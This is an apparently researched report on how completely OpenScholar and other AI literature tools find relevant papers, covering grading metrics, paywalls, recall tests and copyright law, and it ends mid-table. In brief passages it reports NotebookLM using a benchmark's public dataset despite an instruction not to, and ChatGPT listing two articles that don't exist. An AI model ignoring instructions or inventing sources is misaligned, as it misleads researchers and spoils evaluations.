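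Coverage is a score from 1 to 5 for an answer's breadth and depth, given by an expert or by Prometheus, a language model trained to grade answers. A 5 requires "a diverse range of papers and viewpoints", while a 4 allows for a few missing papers. The graders have no list of relevant papers, so an expert has to notice from memory that something is missing, and Prometheus can only compare the answer with the human-written one. Prometheus's coverage scores correlated very weakly with the experts' scores (0.10 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and 0.15 for OpenScholar-8B, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

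Citation recall is no help here, because leaving out a paper doesn't lower it.

Suppose a question about removing microplastics from drinking water has 20 relevant papers, 10 open and 10 paywalled. The experts expect four points: a definition, the main methods, typical removal rates and the difficulty of catching the smallest particles. The open papers cover all four. Six of the paywalled papers report that the methods work much worse in full-size treatment plants than in the laboratory.

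| | Answer from the 10 open papers | Answer from all 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points made | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Citation recall, if every statement has support | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 5, unless the grader knows the plant studies | 5 |
| Relevant papers found | 50% | 100% |
| Reports the poor results in real plants | No | Yes |

A grader who had never read the plant studies would give the first answer full marks on all three measures, even though it could mislead a water company.

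### The comparison with human experts

Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers to the 108 ScholarQA-Multi questions with human-written answers. Twelve of them had also written answers, but none judged answers to their own questions. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to judge an answer but not to search for what it left out.

| Writer | Average words | Average citations | Coverage | Preferred to the human answer | Tied |
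|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | | | |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 4.30 | 51% | 12% |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 4.38 | 70% | 7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 281 | 3.8 | 4.06 | 32% | 14% |

The lengths are from the preprint. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives longer averages from the *Nature* version, of 424 words for the human answers and 706 and 1,447 words for the two OpenScholar systems.

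The 21.6 citations probably don't represent 21.6 different papers, so they are weaker evidence of completeness than they look. In a separate count, OpenScholar-8B cited fewer than ten papers per answer in both computer science and biomedicine. One of its printed answers, about generating training data for reasoning problems, lists the same paper as both its third and its fifth example and cites it five times. The expert gave that answer 4 for coverage and the human answer 2, because the human answer discussed only two or three papers.

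The coverage scores don't follow the number of citations either. OpenScholar-GPT-4o cited less than half as much as OpenScholar-8B, yet it scored slightly higher and won more often. The scores also seem to depend on which answers the experts saw side by side. The reported differences imply that the human answers averaged about 3.5 for coverage when shown next to OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers, but about 4.3 when shown next to answers from GPT-4o without OpenScholar.

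To check whether the experts simply liked longer answers, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions to an average of 333 words. Experts preferred the short version or called it a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The shortened answers averaged 4.6 for coverage, higher than the full answers to all 108 questions. Shortening an answer can't add literature to it, so this is another sign that the coverage score reflects how well an answer presents a subject as much as how many papers it draws on.

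### Outdated and unrepresentative papers

Some experts complained that the papers OpenScholar chose were outdated or less relevant than better-known work. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. Users of Scholar QA later had similar complaints. In 383 neutral or negative comments, Singh and colleagues found that incorrect or missing references were the second most common problem, after requests for more detail.

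One ScholarQA-Multi question asks about recent experiments on the Casimir force, a tiny force between surfaces in a vacuum. The human answer describes experiments from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The citations that show a year in OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer are from 2006 to 2012. The expert gave both answers 5 out of 5 for coverage but preferred the human one because the experiments OpenScholar described were too old for a question about recent progress.

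Such gaps have likely causes other than paywalls. One is that the tests used the older datastore, which ends in January 2023. The cutoff can't explain the Casimir answer, since all three of the human's experiments predate it. OpenScholar's preference for highly cited papers may have favoured the older experiments. Asai and colleagues treat the gaps as a retrieval problem, and suggest improving retrieval by using publication dates and the network of citations between papers.

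Paywalls may still be part of the reason OpenScholar didn't cite some of the papers the experts cited, and anyone could check this with the published data. The experts recorded a Semantic Scholar number for each of their roughly 650 citations. Looking these up in the datastore would show which papers it has in full, which only as abstracts and which not at all. A paywall can't explain why OpenScholar didn't cite a paper it had in full.

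### Whether the tests could detect a paywall effect

The tests could probably have detected only a very large effect. The human answers are a weak standard of completeness, because their writers had about an hour and cited six papers on average. The writers could use paywalled papers, but people in a hurry tend to cite prominent work that is easy to open. If both answers missed an important paywalled study, the comparison did not penalize OpenScholar for it.

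ScholarQABench's choice of fields also helps a system that relies on open papers. It covers computer science and physics, where papers are more often open than in the social sciences, which it leaves out.

The comparison with PaperQA2 doesn't fill the gap, because Asai and colleagues ran that system without the licence-protected papers it can use. Its developers had not released their collection, so the team gave it PDFs of papers suggested by OpenScholar's own retrieval and by Semantic Scholar. PaperQA2 was therefore working largely from papers OpenScholar had found. Singh and colleagues also lacked the collection and connected PaperQA2 to Scholar QA's retrieval instead. Neither test shows how PaperQA2 performs with a university library's subscriptions.

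A proper test would run one system on the same questions with and without the paywalled full texts. The OpenScholar team didn't do this, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to other fields, "particularly those with more restricted access to paper data". Their evaluation gives no direct evidence of how complete OpenScholar's reviews are in law or history.

### Tests by other groups

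*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) compared OpenScholar's datastore with Europe PMC, a free search engine for the life sciences, by having the same language model answer ScholarQABench questions with evidence from each. With Europe PMC, the model's combined score for citation precision and recall rose from 67.0 to 73.8 in biomedicine and from 68.5 to 79.4 in neuroscience. Paywalled full texts can't explain the improvement, because the Europe PMC tool also uses only abstracts for papers that aren't open. Newer papers or the different search method might explain it. The researchers have a stake in the result, since their organisation hosts Europe PMC.

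The same paper reports a harder test, with 419 claims about interactions between proteins and other molecules in cells. Each system had to decide whether the literature supported each claim, refuted it or left it uncertain. OpenScholar's pipeline, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, agreed with the experts on 43% of the claims. ProClaim, a system built for this task, agreed with them on 75% using the same model. The two pipelines differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't show how much missing papers contributed to it.

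Outside these fields, the most useful test is of Asta, the Ai2 research assistant that now includes Scholar QA. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked it ten questions about the study of science itself, such as how to measure a researcher's impact, and repeated them four days later. Depending on the question, between 34% and 95% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second.

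The lowest figure was for a question about the open access citation advantage. The first report cited 38 papers and the second 29, with 13 in common, so together they cited 54 different papers. If all 54 were relevant, the first report's recall was at most 70% and the second's at most 54%. The collection can hardly have changed in four days, so chance variation can make a single run miss as many papers as a substantial paywall would. Running the same question several times and combining the references is an easy way to recover some of the missed papers.

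Asta's searches also favoured open papers. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa recorded about 250 passages from open full-text papers per question, but only about 11 abstracts from the much larger index that includes paywalled papers. Three of the 20 runs returned no abstracts. Asta could still include a paywalled paper if one of the open passages cited it, because it can then use that paper's abstract.

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covered far more subjects. It used published survey articles to generate 21,400 questions in 75 fields, including the humanities and social sciences, and tested 18 AI systems. Scores averaged 4.8 percentage points lower in the humanities than in the physical sciences, a small gap that could have many causes. The best system, Perplexity's deep research tool, covered 75% of the expected points overall, but fully met fewer than 11% of those that required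 citing a particular paper. Even this benchmark probably leans towards open literature, because the team could download the full text of only 134,000 of the 615,000 candidate surveys.

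## Measuring how many relevant papers a review found

A user can measure OpenScholar's recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, on any topic that already has a trusted list of those papers. OpenScholar's own benchmark has no such lists. Recall figures for other AI tools are a poor substitute because they range from 4% to 95% in comparisons with completed reviews. Checking OpenScholar's results against a trusted list also shows how many misses might be due to paywalls and how many to poor searching, which better access wouldn't fix.

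### A recall test

1. Choose a systematic review that searched subscription databases as well as free ones, and copy its list of included studies. If there isn't one, ask an expert for a list, though it will favour papers that the expert already knows.
2. Remove papers published after the datastore ends, which is October 2024 for version 3. OpenScholar would miss many of these because of their date, whether or not they are paywalled. Keep papers from before 1970, since a reader would still want them.
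3. Look up each paper's access status by DOI in Unpaywall or OpenAlex.
4. Ask OpenScholar the review's question. One answer cites about ten papers, so it can't find more than about 20% of a list of 50. Split the question into narrower ones, run each several times and combine the citations.
5. Match the cited papers to the list by DOI, or by title if there is no DOI. Count a preprint and its journal version as one paper.
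6. Divide the number of matches by the number of papers on the list. Then do the same for the open papers and the paywalled papers separately.
7. Record why OpenScholar missed each of the others, using the four causes below.

A review published after October 2024 works best, because an older one may be in the datastore, and OpenScholar could then find the studies through the review itself. The live searches may still find a newer review, so it helps to check whether any answer cites it. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a search by NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents, because it had used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to.

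Even a good systematic review misses some papers. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, compared the AI research assistant Elicit with four completed health reviews. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the reviews had missed. So if OpenScholar cites a paper that isn't on the list, an assessor can check it against the review's inclusion rules before calling it irrelevant, and add it to the list if it qualifies.

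### Four causes of a missed paper

Each cause needs a different remedy. A paper counts as "retrieved" here if at least one of its passages reached the language model, so a paper that the reranker discarded does not count.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the collection | The datastore has no document with the paper's Semantic Scholar number | Searching another database |
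| Present only as an abstract | The document has the label s2ag, and no passage reached the model | Getting the full text |
| Present but not retrieved | The document has the label s2orc, and no passage reached the model | Rewording or dividing the question |
| Retrieved but not cited | A passage reached the model, but the answer doesn't cite the paper | Asking a narrower question |

To identify the last cause, that the model received passages from a paper but didn't use them, a user has to run OpenScholar locally and save the passages it gives the model. Someone with only the finished answers can still look up which papers are absent or present as abstracts.

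Lau and Golder's results allow a similar breakdown for Elicit, which searches Semantic Scholar's records. Elicit first picked the 500 papers that best matched the question, then screened them against the review's criteria. The table gives totals for the studies Elicit missed.

| Review | Missed | Not in Semantic Scholar | Paywalled, not among the 500 | Open, not among the 500 | Among the 500 but screened out |
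|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 42 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity schemes | 38 | 5 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 16 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 29 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| All four | 125 | 15 | 25 | 51 | 34 |

Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit's low recall was more likely due to its searching than to a lack of access. The physical activity review fits that conclusion, since all the missed studies that were in Semantic Scholar but not among the 500 were open access. The breast reconstruction review fits it less well, since nearly half of the missed studies were paywalled papers that Elicit never picked.

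Paywalls may also have contributed to the last column. Elicit rejected some studies because the outcomes or the patients' ages were unclear, and abstracts often omit these details. The paper doesn't report how many of the 70 studies Elicit found were open, so readers can't use it to calculate whether Elicit missed paywalled studies more often than open ones.

When a search misses relevant papers, looking them up directly in the collection can rule out their absence as the main cause. *Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews* looked up 131 relevant records and found 128 in OpenAlex. A keyword search of PubMed found 117, and following citations and related papers in OpenAlex added five. OpenAlex therefore had at least six relevant records that neither method found.

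### An example with 50 papers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a systematic review asks whether school gardens lead children to eat more vegetables. Six of its 56 papers were published after October 2024. Of the other 50, 28 are open and 22 are paywalled. A user divides the question into four narrower ones, runs each three times and gets 24 different papers, 18 of which are also in the systematic review.

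| Result | Open papers | Paywalled papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Absent from the collection | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Present only as an abstract | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Present but not retrieved | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| **Recall** | **50%** | **18%** | **36%** |

Overall recall is 36% (18 ÷ 50). Precision is 75% (18 ÷ 24), or higher if some of the other six papers turn out to be eligible.

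The two recall figures give a rough idea of what full access would add. If OpenScholar had found paywalled papers at the same rate as open ones, it would have found 11 of the 22 instead of 4, and overall recall would have risen from 36% to 50%. So about 7 of the 32 misses are due to paywalls, and the other 25 would probably remain even with full access.

That is fewer than the 11 paywalled papers in the abstract row, because having the full text doesn't guarantee retrieval. OpenScholar had the full text of 21 papers on the list. It cited 13, retrieved 3 without citing them, and failed to retrieve 5, or about a quarter. It would probably have missed some of the 11 even with their full text.

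A single list of 50 papers is too short to measure the gap between open and paywalled recall precisely. The gap is 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 56. Combining several reviews from the same field would narrow the interval. The paywalled papers may also be older or less cited than the open ones, and both would lower their recall regardless of access. With enough papers, a user can check the effect of age by comparing open and paywalled papers from the same years.

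### The Spanish plume test

The test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the clearest evidence that access can change recall a lot. They gave all five AI tools the same prompt, which asked for every peer-reviewed article containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and for evidence that the phrase appeared in each one. The prompt also named the four sources behind the 102-article benchmark.

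| Tool | Model | Articles found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7% |
| All five together | | 57 | 56% |

Gemini's output gave a count of 35 articles but listed only 16, so the combined figure could be slightly too low. The differences between the tools don't show which model is best, because websites blocked some tools but not others, and the researchers didn't control login state the same way for all five.

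They then ran a controlled comparison with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both run on the user's computer and can use a browser where the user is signed in. Each agent searched once with cleared cookies and once after a researcher had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. With the sign-in, Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79.

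The prompt was the same in both runs and the reasoning effort was always at its maximum, so neither explains the increase. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so chance could explain part of the increase. But chance is very unlikely to explain a near doubling in one agent and a fivefold increase in the other.

The login gave the agents access to additional databases and full texts. The most important database was Web of Science, which neither agent could use without a subscription. But it searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and has 11 results for "Spanish plume", compared with 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full texts. So Web of Science probably accounts for few of the 40 articles that Codex gained. Most of the increase came from the publisher Wiley. Codex went from finding 21 of its 62 articles to 53, and Claude Code from 12 to 53. Most of the articles mention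 the plume only in passing, so an agent often has to search full texts to find the phrase.

Signing in also got the agents past websites that had blocked them as robots. Before login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals because the site blocked its requests, even though all 11 are free to read. Codex, which the site didn't block, found eight. Al Kalbani and colleagues can't separate the effect of getting past these blocks from the effect of gaining subscription access. They also group the articles by publisher, not access status, so they don't report separate recall for open and paywalled articles.

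An article's age also affected whether the tools found it. Before login, Codex found 28% of the articles from before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onwards. After login, it found 72% and 74%. Claude Code still found 39% of the older articles after login, compared with 93% of the newest. Older *Weather* articles can be hard to find even with a subscription, because Wiley offers the text of those from before about 2005 only as scanned images, in which software can't search for a phrase. The five tools in the original comparison found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles of that age, compared with 7 of 11 in other journals.

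In a later part of the study, the researchers gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked each for a synthesis. Codex cited 27 articles, NotebookLM 41 and Claude Code 79. Leaving out articles with only passing mentions may be reasonable, but Codex also omitted 5 of the 18 substantial articles and NotebookLM omitted 2. A library login would not prevent these "retrieved but not cited" misses, because the tools already had the articles.

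The results don't transfer directly to OpenScholar. A coding agent can open one website after another and use whatever the browser can reach. OpenScholar can't use paywalled full texts, even if the user is signed in to a library in the same browser. The task was also different, because the agents had to list every article containing a phrase, while OpenScholar answers a question and has little reason to cite an article that mentions the plume once. Its recall on the 102 articles could well be lower than the 41% Codex achieved without a login.

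Anyone could check which of the articles are in the datastore, because the list is public and all of them predate October 2024. The 1968 paper by Carlson and Ludlam that first described the mechanism is certainly missing, because it is too old for peS2o.

### Other comparisons with completed reviews

Most other comparisons also found that AI tools missed at least half of the relevant studies, but the newest reported a recall of 95%. The results differ partly because the comparisons counted different things.

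In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to search PubMed for studies of AI in dental implant treatment. Two reviewers doing the same search by hand found 23 eligible articles. ChatGPT found 11 of them and listed two more that don't exist.

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested whether search tools could find the 59 studies included in four systematic reviews of a type of pacemaker treatment. They asked ChatGPT-5 for as many clinical studies as each review included, so its recall and precision should be about equal. In their main test, which also covered Elicit, two other AI tools and PubMed, they took at most ten results per query. Together, the five tools found 33 of the 59 studies.

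The highest figure comes from *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues. Half of the authors work for Elicit and half for the drug company Pfizer. They used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as search queries and checked how many of the studies included in those reviews came up.

| Comparison | Tool and data source | Benchmark | Recall | Precision |
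|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Codex, open web without a library login | 102 articles on the Spanish plume | 41% | 100% |
| Lau and Golder | Elicit, Semantic Scholar | Four health reviews | 39.5% (25.5–69.2%) | 41.8% |
| Bencze and colleagues | ChatGPT deep research, PubMed | 23 articles on dental implants | 47.8% | 85% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, web search | 59 studies from four heart reviews | 42% | About 42% |
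| Tang and colleagues | Elicit, its own collection | 7,532 studies from 888 Cochrane reviews | 95.0% | Not reported |

Two rows give very different results for Elicit. Lau and Golder counted the studies left after screening, while Tang and colleagues counted those that came up in the search. If we also count the studies in Lau and Golder's 500 search results that Elicit then screened out, Elicit found 104 of the reviews' 195 studies, or 53%, which is still far below 95%.

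Elicit has probably improved since early 2025, but the newer test was also easier in some ways. It included only studies with a working DOI, which leaves out many old papers and reports. The 95% recall is also hard to interpret without the precision or the number of papers each query returned, because a search that returned every paper in the database would score 100%. Elicit now lets users gather up to 40,000 papers for one review, compared with 500 in the earlier test. Such a wide search is useful for a systematic review because people or software will screen the results. OpenScholar's answers contain only the few papers left after filtering, so Lau and Golder's 39.5% is the closer comparison.

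Professional searches also accept very low precision in exchange for high recall. In *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, the reviews' own searches had a median precision of 0.83%, or about 120 records retrieved for each study included. Smart Search, part of a commercial program for systematic reviews, makes the same tradeoff. *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review* reports that it found 76.8% of the studies in a set of Cochrane reviews with a precision of 1.81%, while GPT-4 found 13.0% of the studies.

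Low recall was typical of early chatbots. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, which covers research up to January 2025, found three studies of literature searching, which reported recall between 4% and 32%. Newer models can still have low recall, even on a small task. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, human reviewers found eight relevant systematic reviews in PubMed, and each version of GPT-5 found two of them.

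The wording of the request can matter as much as access. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote PubMed searches for 81 systematic reviews. Average recall was 62%, and 18 of the searches found none of the relevant studies. With a better prompt, average recall rose to 87% and only three searches found none of them. The database was the same each time, so paywalls don't explain the improvement. If OpenScholar's recall is low, it makes sense to reword the question before concluding that the collection lacks the papers.

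None of these comparisons reports recall separately for open and paywalled papers. They show that AI tools can miss many relevant papers, but not how many they miss because of paywalls.

### Estimating the total from two searches

If nobody has made a list of the relevant papers, capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many exist. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. With papers, the two catches are two separate searches.

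estimated total = papers found by search A × papers found by search B ÷ papers found by both

Suppose search A finds 60 relevant papers, search B finds 50, and 30 are in both. Search B found half of A's papers, so it presumably finds about half of all relevant papers. If 50 papers are half, the total is 100. The searches found 80 different papers between them, so about 20 would still be missing.

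The method assumes that the searches are independent and that each search is equally likely to find any given relevant paper. Both assumptions fail if the searches cover mainly open-access papers. The next table uses the same counts of 60, 50 and 30 papers, but for a topic that has 160 relevant papers.

| | Papers that exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
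| Open | 88 | 56 | 47 | 30 | 88 |
| Paywalled | 72 | 4 | 3 | 0 | None possible |
| All | 160 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The estimate is right for the open papers but leaves out 60 of the 72 paywalled ones. The two searches' results overlap mostly because both searches tend to miss paywalled papers, but under the formula, a large overlap implies that they have found most of the literature. If neither search could find any paywalled papers, the estimate would be the same whether there were ten of them or a thousand.

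The Spanish plume results show the same problem with real searches. Before login, Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have shared at least 25 (42 + 40 − 57). That makes the estimated total at most 67 (42 × 40 ÷ 25), but the true number is 102. After login, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79. The study doesn't give their overlap, but it must be between 59 and 79, so the estimate would be between 82 and 110.

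Searches with two different AI tools may not be independent. Booth, in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, notes that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus (another AI search tool) all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, and asks what searching all three adds. OpenScholar relies on it too, so pairing OpenScholar with any of them will usually give too low an estimate of the total, which is best read as a minimum.

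A subscription database such as Web of Science is a better choice for the second search, but it can cause the opposite error. If one search finds mainly open papers and the other mainly paywalled ones, they will share few papers and the estimate will be too high. Calculating the open and paywalled totals separately, as in the table, helps avoid this. If the searches share no paywalled papers, or only one or two, they can't give a useful estimate of how many paywalled papers exist.

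## Why paywalled papers are left out and how to add them

The OpenScholar team left out paywalled full texts to respect licences and copyright, and could hardly have published a datastore that contained them. But a user with access to a university library can usually get the few paywalled papers that matter most to a review and read them directly.

### Reading, mining, storing and sharing

Permission to read a paper doesn't include permission to copy it into a database, let alone to give the database away. The table shows four uses of the paywalled Lyon trial.

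| Use | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A doctor opens the article through a university library | The subscription allows it |
| Mining | Software copies the article and extracts the rate of side effects | EU and UK law allow it for research, within limits; in the US it depends on fair use and the library's contract |
| Storing passages | The university keeps the article as 18 searchable passages on its own server | EU research organisations may keep secure copies for research; using them to answer questions is less certain |
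| Redistributing | The university posts the passages for anyone to download | The publisher has to agree |

The OpenScholar team needed the right to redistribute the text in its datastore, because anyone can download all 234 million passages. Downloading them also lets readers check what the datastore holds.

Even without copyright, the University of Washington's library subscriptions probably wouldn't have let the team add paywalled papers. Publishers' contracts usually limit access to a university's own members and visitors, and usually ban systematic downloading. The team doesn't mention such contracts. Six members took part in legal discussions about paper licensing, according to the preprint's list of contributions. Asai and colleagues say that people are still debating how to use data fairly in retrieval, and they leave copyright-protected papers to future work.

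A company that runs a closed service can buy a licence that forbids redistribution, or keep the texts on its own servers and argue that its use is lawful. So wanting to release the datastore probably rules out more papers than copyright alone would.

Republishing even free-to-read text carries some risk. Kandpal and colleagues note that rights holders have used takedown notices under US copyright law against the Pile, an earlier public collection of training text. They also warn that a licence on a collection doesn't cover the documents in it. Ai2 releases peS2o under such a licence, ODC-By, so downloading it gives a user no new right to republish a bronze paper. A third or more of the full texts have no open licence.

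### EU and UK law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies for purposes such as verifying results, if they store them securely, and publishers can't remove these rights by contract. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, even for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. Neither article allows publishing the copies.

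The UK exception dates from 2014 and is narrower. It lets researchers make copies for computational analysis if they have lawful access to the work and their research is non-commercial. Publishers can't override it by contract, but researchers can't pass the copies to anyone else without permission.

It isn't clear that these exceptions cover a system that retrieves a passage and writes an answer from it. Counting how often 10,000 papers mention nausea is plainly mining, but an answer that gives a reader the substance of one paper looks more like a substitute for reading it.

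The EU's highest court has its first chance to address this in a dispute about news. Like Company, a Hungarian web portal operator, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used its articles in answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November that retrieval-augmented generation may involve technical copies of the articles, and that whether those copies matter legally or are freely permitted depends on the circumstances. Anyone may use facts freely, but according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, a chatbot provider could infringe by scraping past a paywall or by giving answers that let people skip the article.

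The directive excludes scientific journals from the special press right at issue, so the judgment won't settle the matter for them. Journal publishers would have to rely on ordinary copyright, which also covers copying. If the same reasoning did apply to journals, OpenScholar could state that the Lyon drug prevented two migraine days a month, since that is a fact. An answer that followed the article's wording closely enough to replace it would be riskier.

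The opinion doesn't bind the court, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) reports that Google has invoked Article 4 and a separate exception for temporary copies. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urge the court to be cautious, so the ruling may well settle less than researchers would like.

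### US law after the ROSS ruling

The US has no specific exception for text mining. Courts decide whether the copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

The newest appeals ruling concerns ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' rival service, Westlaw. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this wasn't fair use, mainly because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a highly similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*).

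That has little bearing on retrieval. ROSS used the protected headnotes for training, but its engine searched about ten million court opinions that nobody owns and returned only passages from them. If OpenScholar included paywalled papers, the protected text would be in the collection itself, and the system would pass it to a language model that writes new prose. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

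The emphasis on competition could still matter, because a commercial review tool that replaced a publisher's own research assistant would resemble ROSS more than a laboratory's private index does. The ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, not those in Seattle, where Ai2 is based.

The same court had ruled more favorably on copying in April 2026. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, it found that UpCodes was probably making fair use of technical standards by republishing them in a searchable database of building codes. But those standards had become part of the law, and their owner failed to prove harm to its market. A journal publisher that depends on subscription income would have a stronger case.

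News publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the court may rule directly on whether retrieval is fair use under US law. The news publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, as summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The judge had not ruled by early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

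Two older decisions from the appeals court above that judge support different conclusions about journal articles. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the court held that it wasn't fair use for an oil company's scientist to photocopy journal articles for his files, partly because publishers already sold licences for such copies. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), it allowed Google to scan millions of books, make them searchable and show snippets. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, relies on the first case and argues that Google's use in the second differs from AI training.

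OpenScholar's design falls between them. Google showed up to three snippets per search of a book, each about an eighth of a page. OpenScholar can give its model three 250-word passages from one paper, about 17% of the average paper's full text. The model then paraphrases the passages, which helps if the answer uses only the facts but hurts if readers no longer need the paper.

The US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training doesn't resolve this either. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells copying licences for publishers, highlights the Office's statement that retrieval-augmented generation "also involves the reproduction of copyrighted works". Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that the Office considers training more likely to be transformative when the model serves research or analysis. The Office is more doubtful about retrieval that produces summaries of the retrieved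 works. OpenScholar serves research but produces such summaries. The report is also only advisory, so courts can disagree with it.

### The argument over open-only collections

Supporters of open collections care most about being able to check a collection's contents and sources. If a review omits a paper, a user can search OpenScholar's datastore to learn whether it is there in full, as an abstract or not at all. No one outside a company can do that with its private index. Asai and colleagues similarly complain that earlier literature tools often relied on closed models and services that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Open papers also let readers without a subscription check a claim against its source, which matters a good deal to a doctor in a small hospital or a researcher in a poor country.

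Critics reply that a transparent collection is still incomplete. Poe and Dryer (2026) describe a "missing middle" in AI-written reviews, which cite a few classics and many recent papers but little from the mid-1990s to the early 2020s. They blame publishers' paywalls. The Spanish plume test partly supports them. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, and conclude that lack of access limited the tools more than lack of ability. The benchmark has just four articles from before 1995, too few to show whether the tools do better on the classics.

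Publishers and other rights holders generally want AI companies to pay for licences. The Copyright Alliance argues that a market for AI training licences already exists, and that courts should count harm to it. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the same group, Madigan (2026) reads the ROSS ruling as a warning to AI companies. Licensing would give tools lawful access to full texts and fund the journals that publish them. But a developer would have to negotiate with many publishers, and outsiders could almost never download the resulting collection.

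In 2024, some academics complained that Taylor & Francis had licensed their work to Microsoft without consulting them. The same year, the International Coalition of Library Consortia, whose members negotiate subscriptions for libraries, objected to contract terms that forbid AI uses the law would otherwise allow. Universities may also pay twice for the same articles, once for a subscription and again for an AI tool that searches them.

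Library groups have also opposed rights holders in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting ROSS with the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance called the ruling against ROSS a disservice to fair use. The group represents writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, so authors are on both sides of this dispute.

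The case for including only open-access papers in a public datastore seems strong, because the alternative is usually a collection that nobody can inspect. But that is a poor reason for a reviewer to use only open-access papers. A reviewer can start from the open collection and add paywalled papers one at a time, listing each by DOI so that anyone with access can check it.

### Five ways to reach the paywalled papers

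| Route | What it adds | Cost | Permission | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' and database owners' AI tools | One publisher's full texts, or abstracts from many publishers | Usually an institutional subscription | Part of the subscription | The cited papers, but not the whole collection or its ranking |
| Licensed connections to AI assistants | Articles from the publishers that take part | An AI plan, and often a fee or subscription for the content | The publisher's licence sets the limits | The cited papers, and sometimes the passages |
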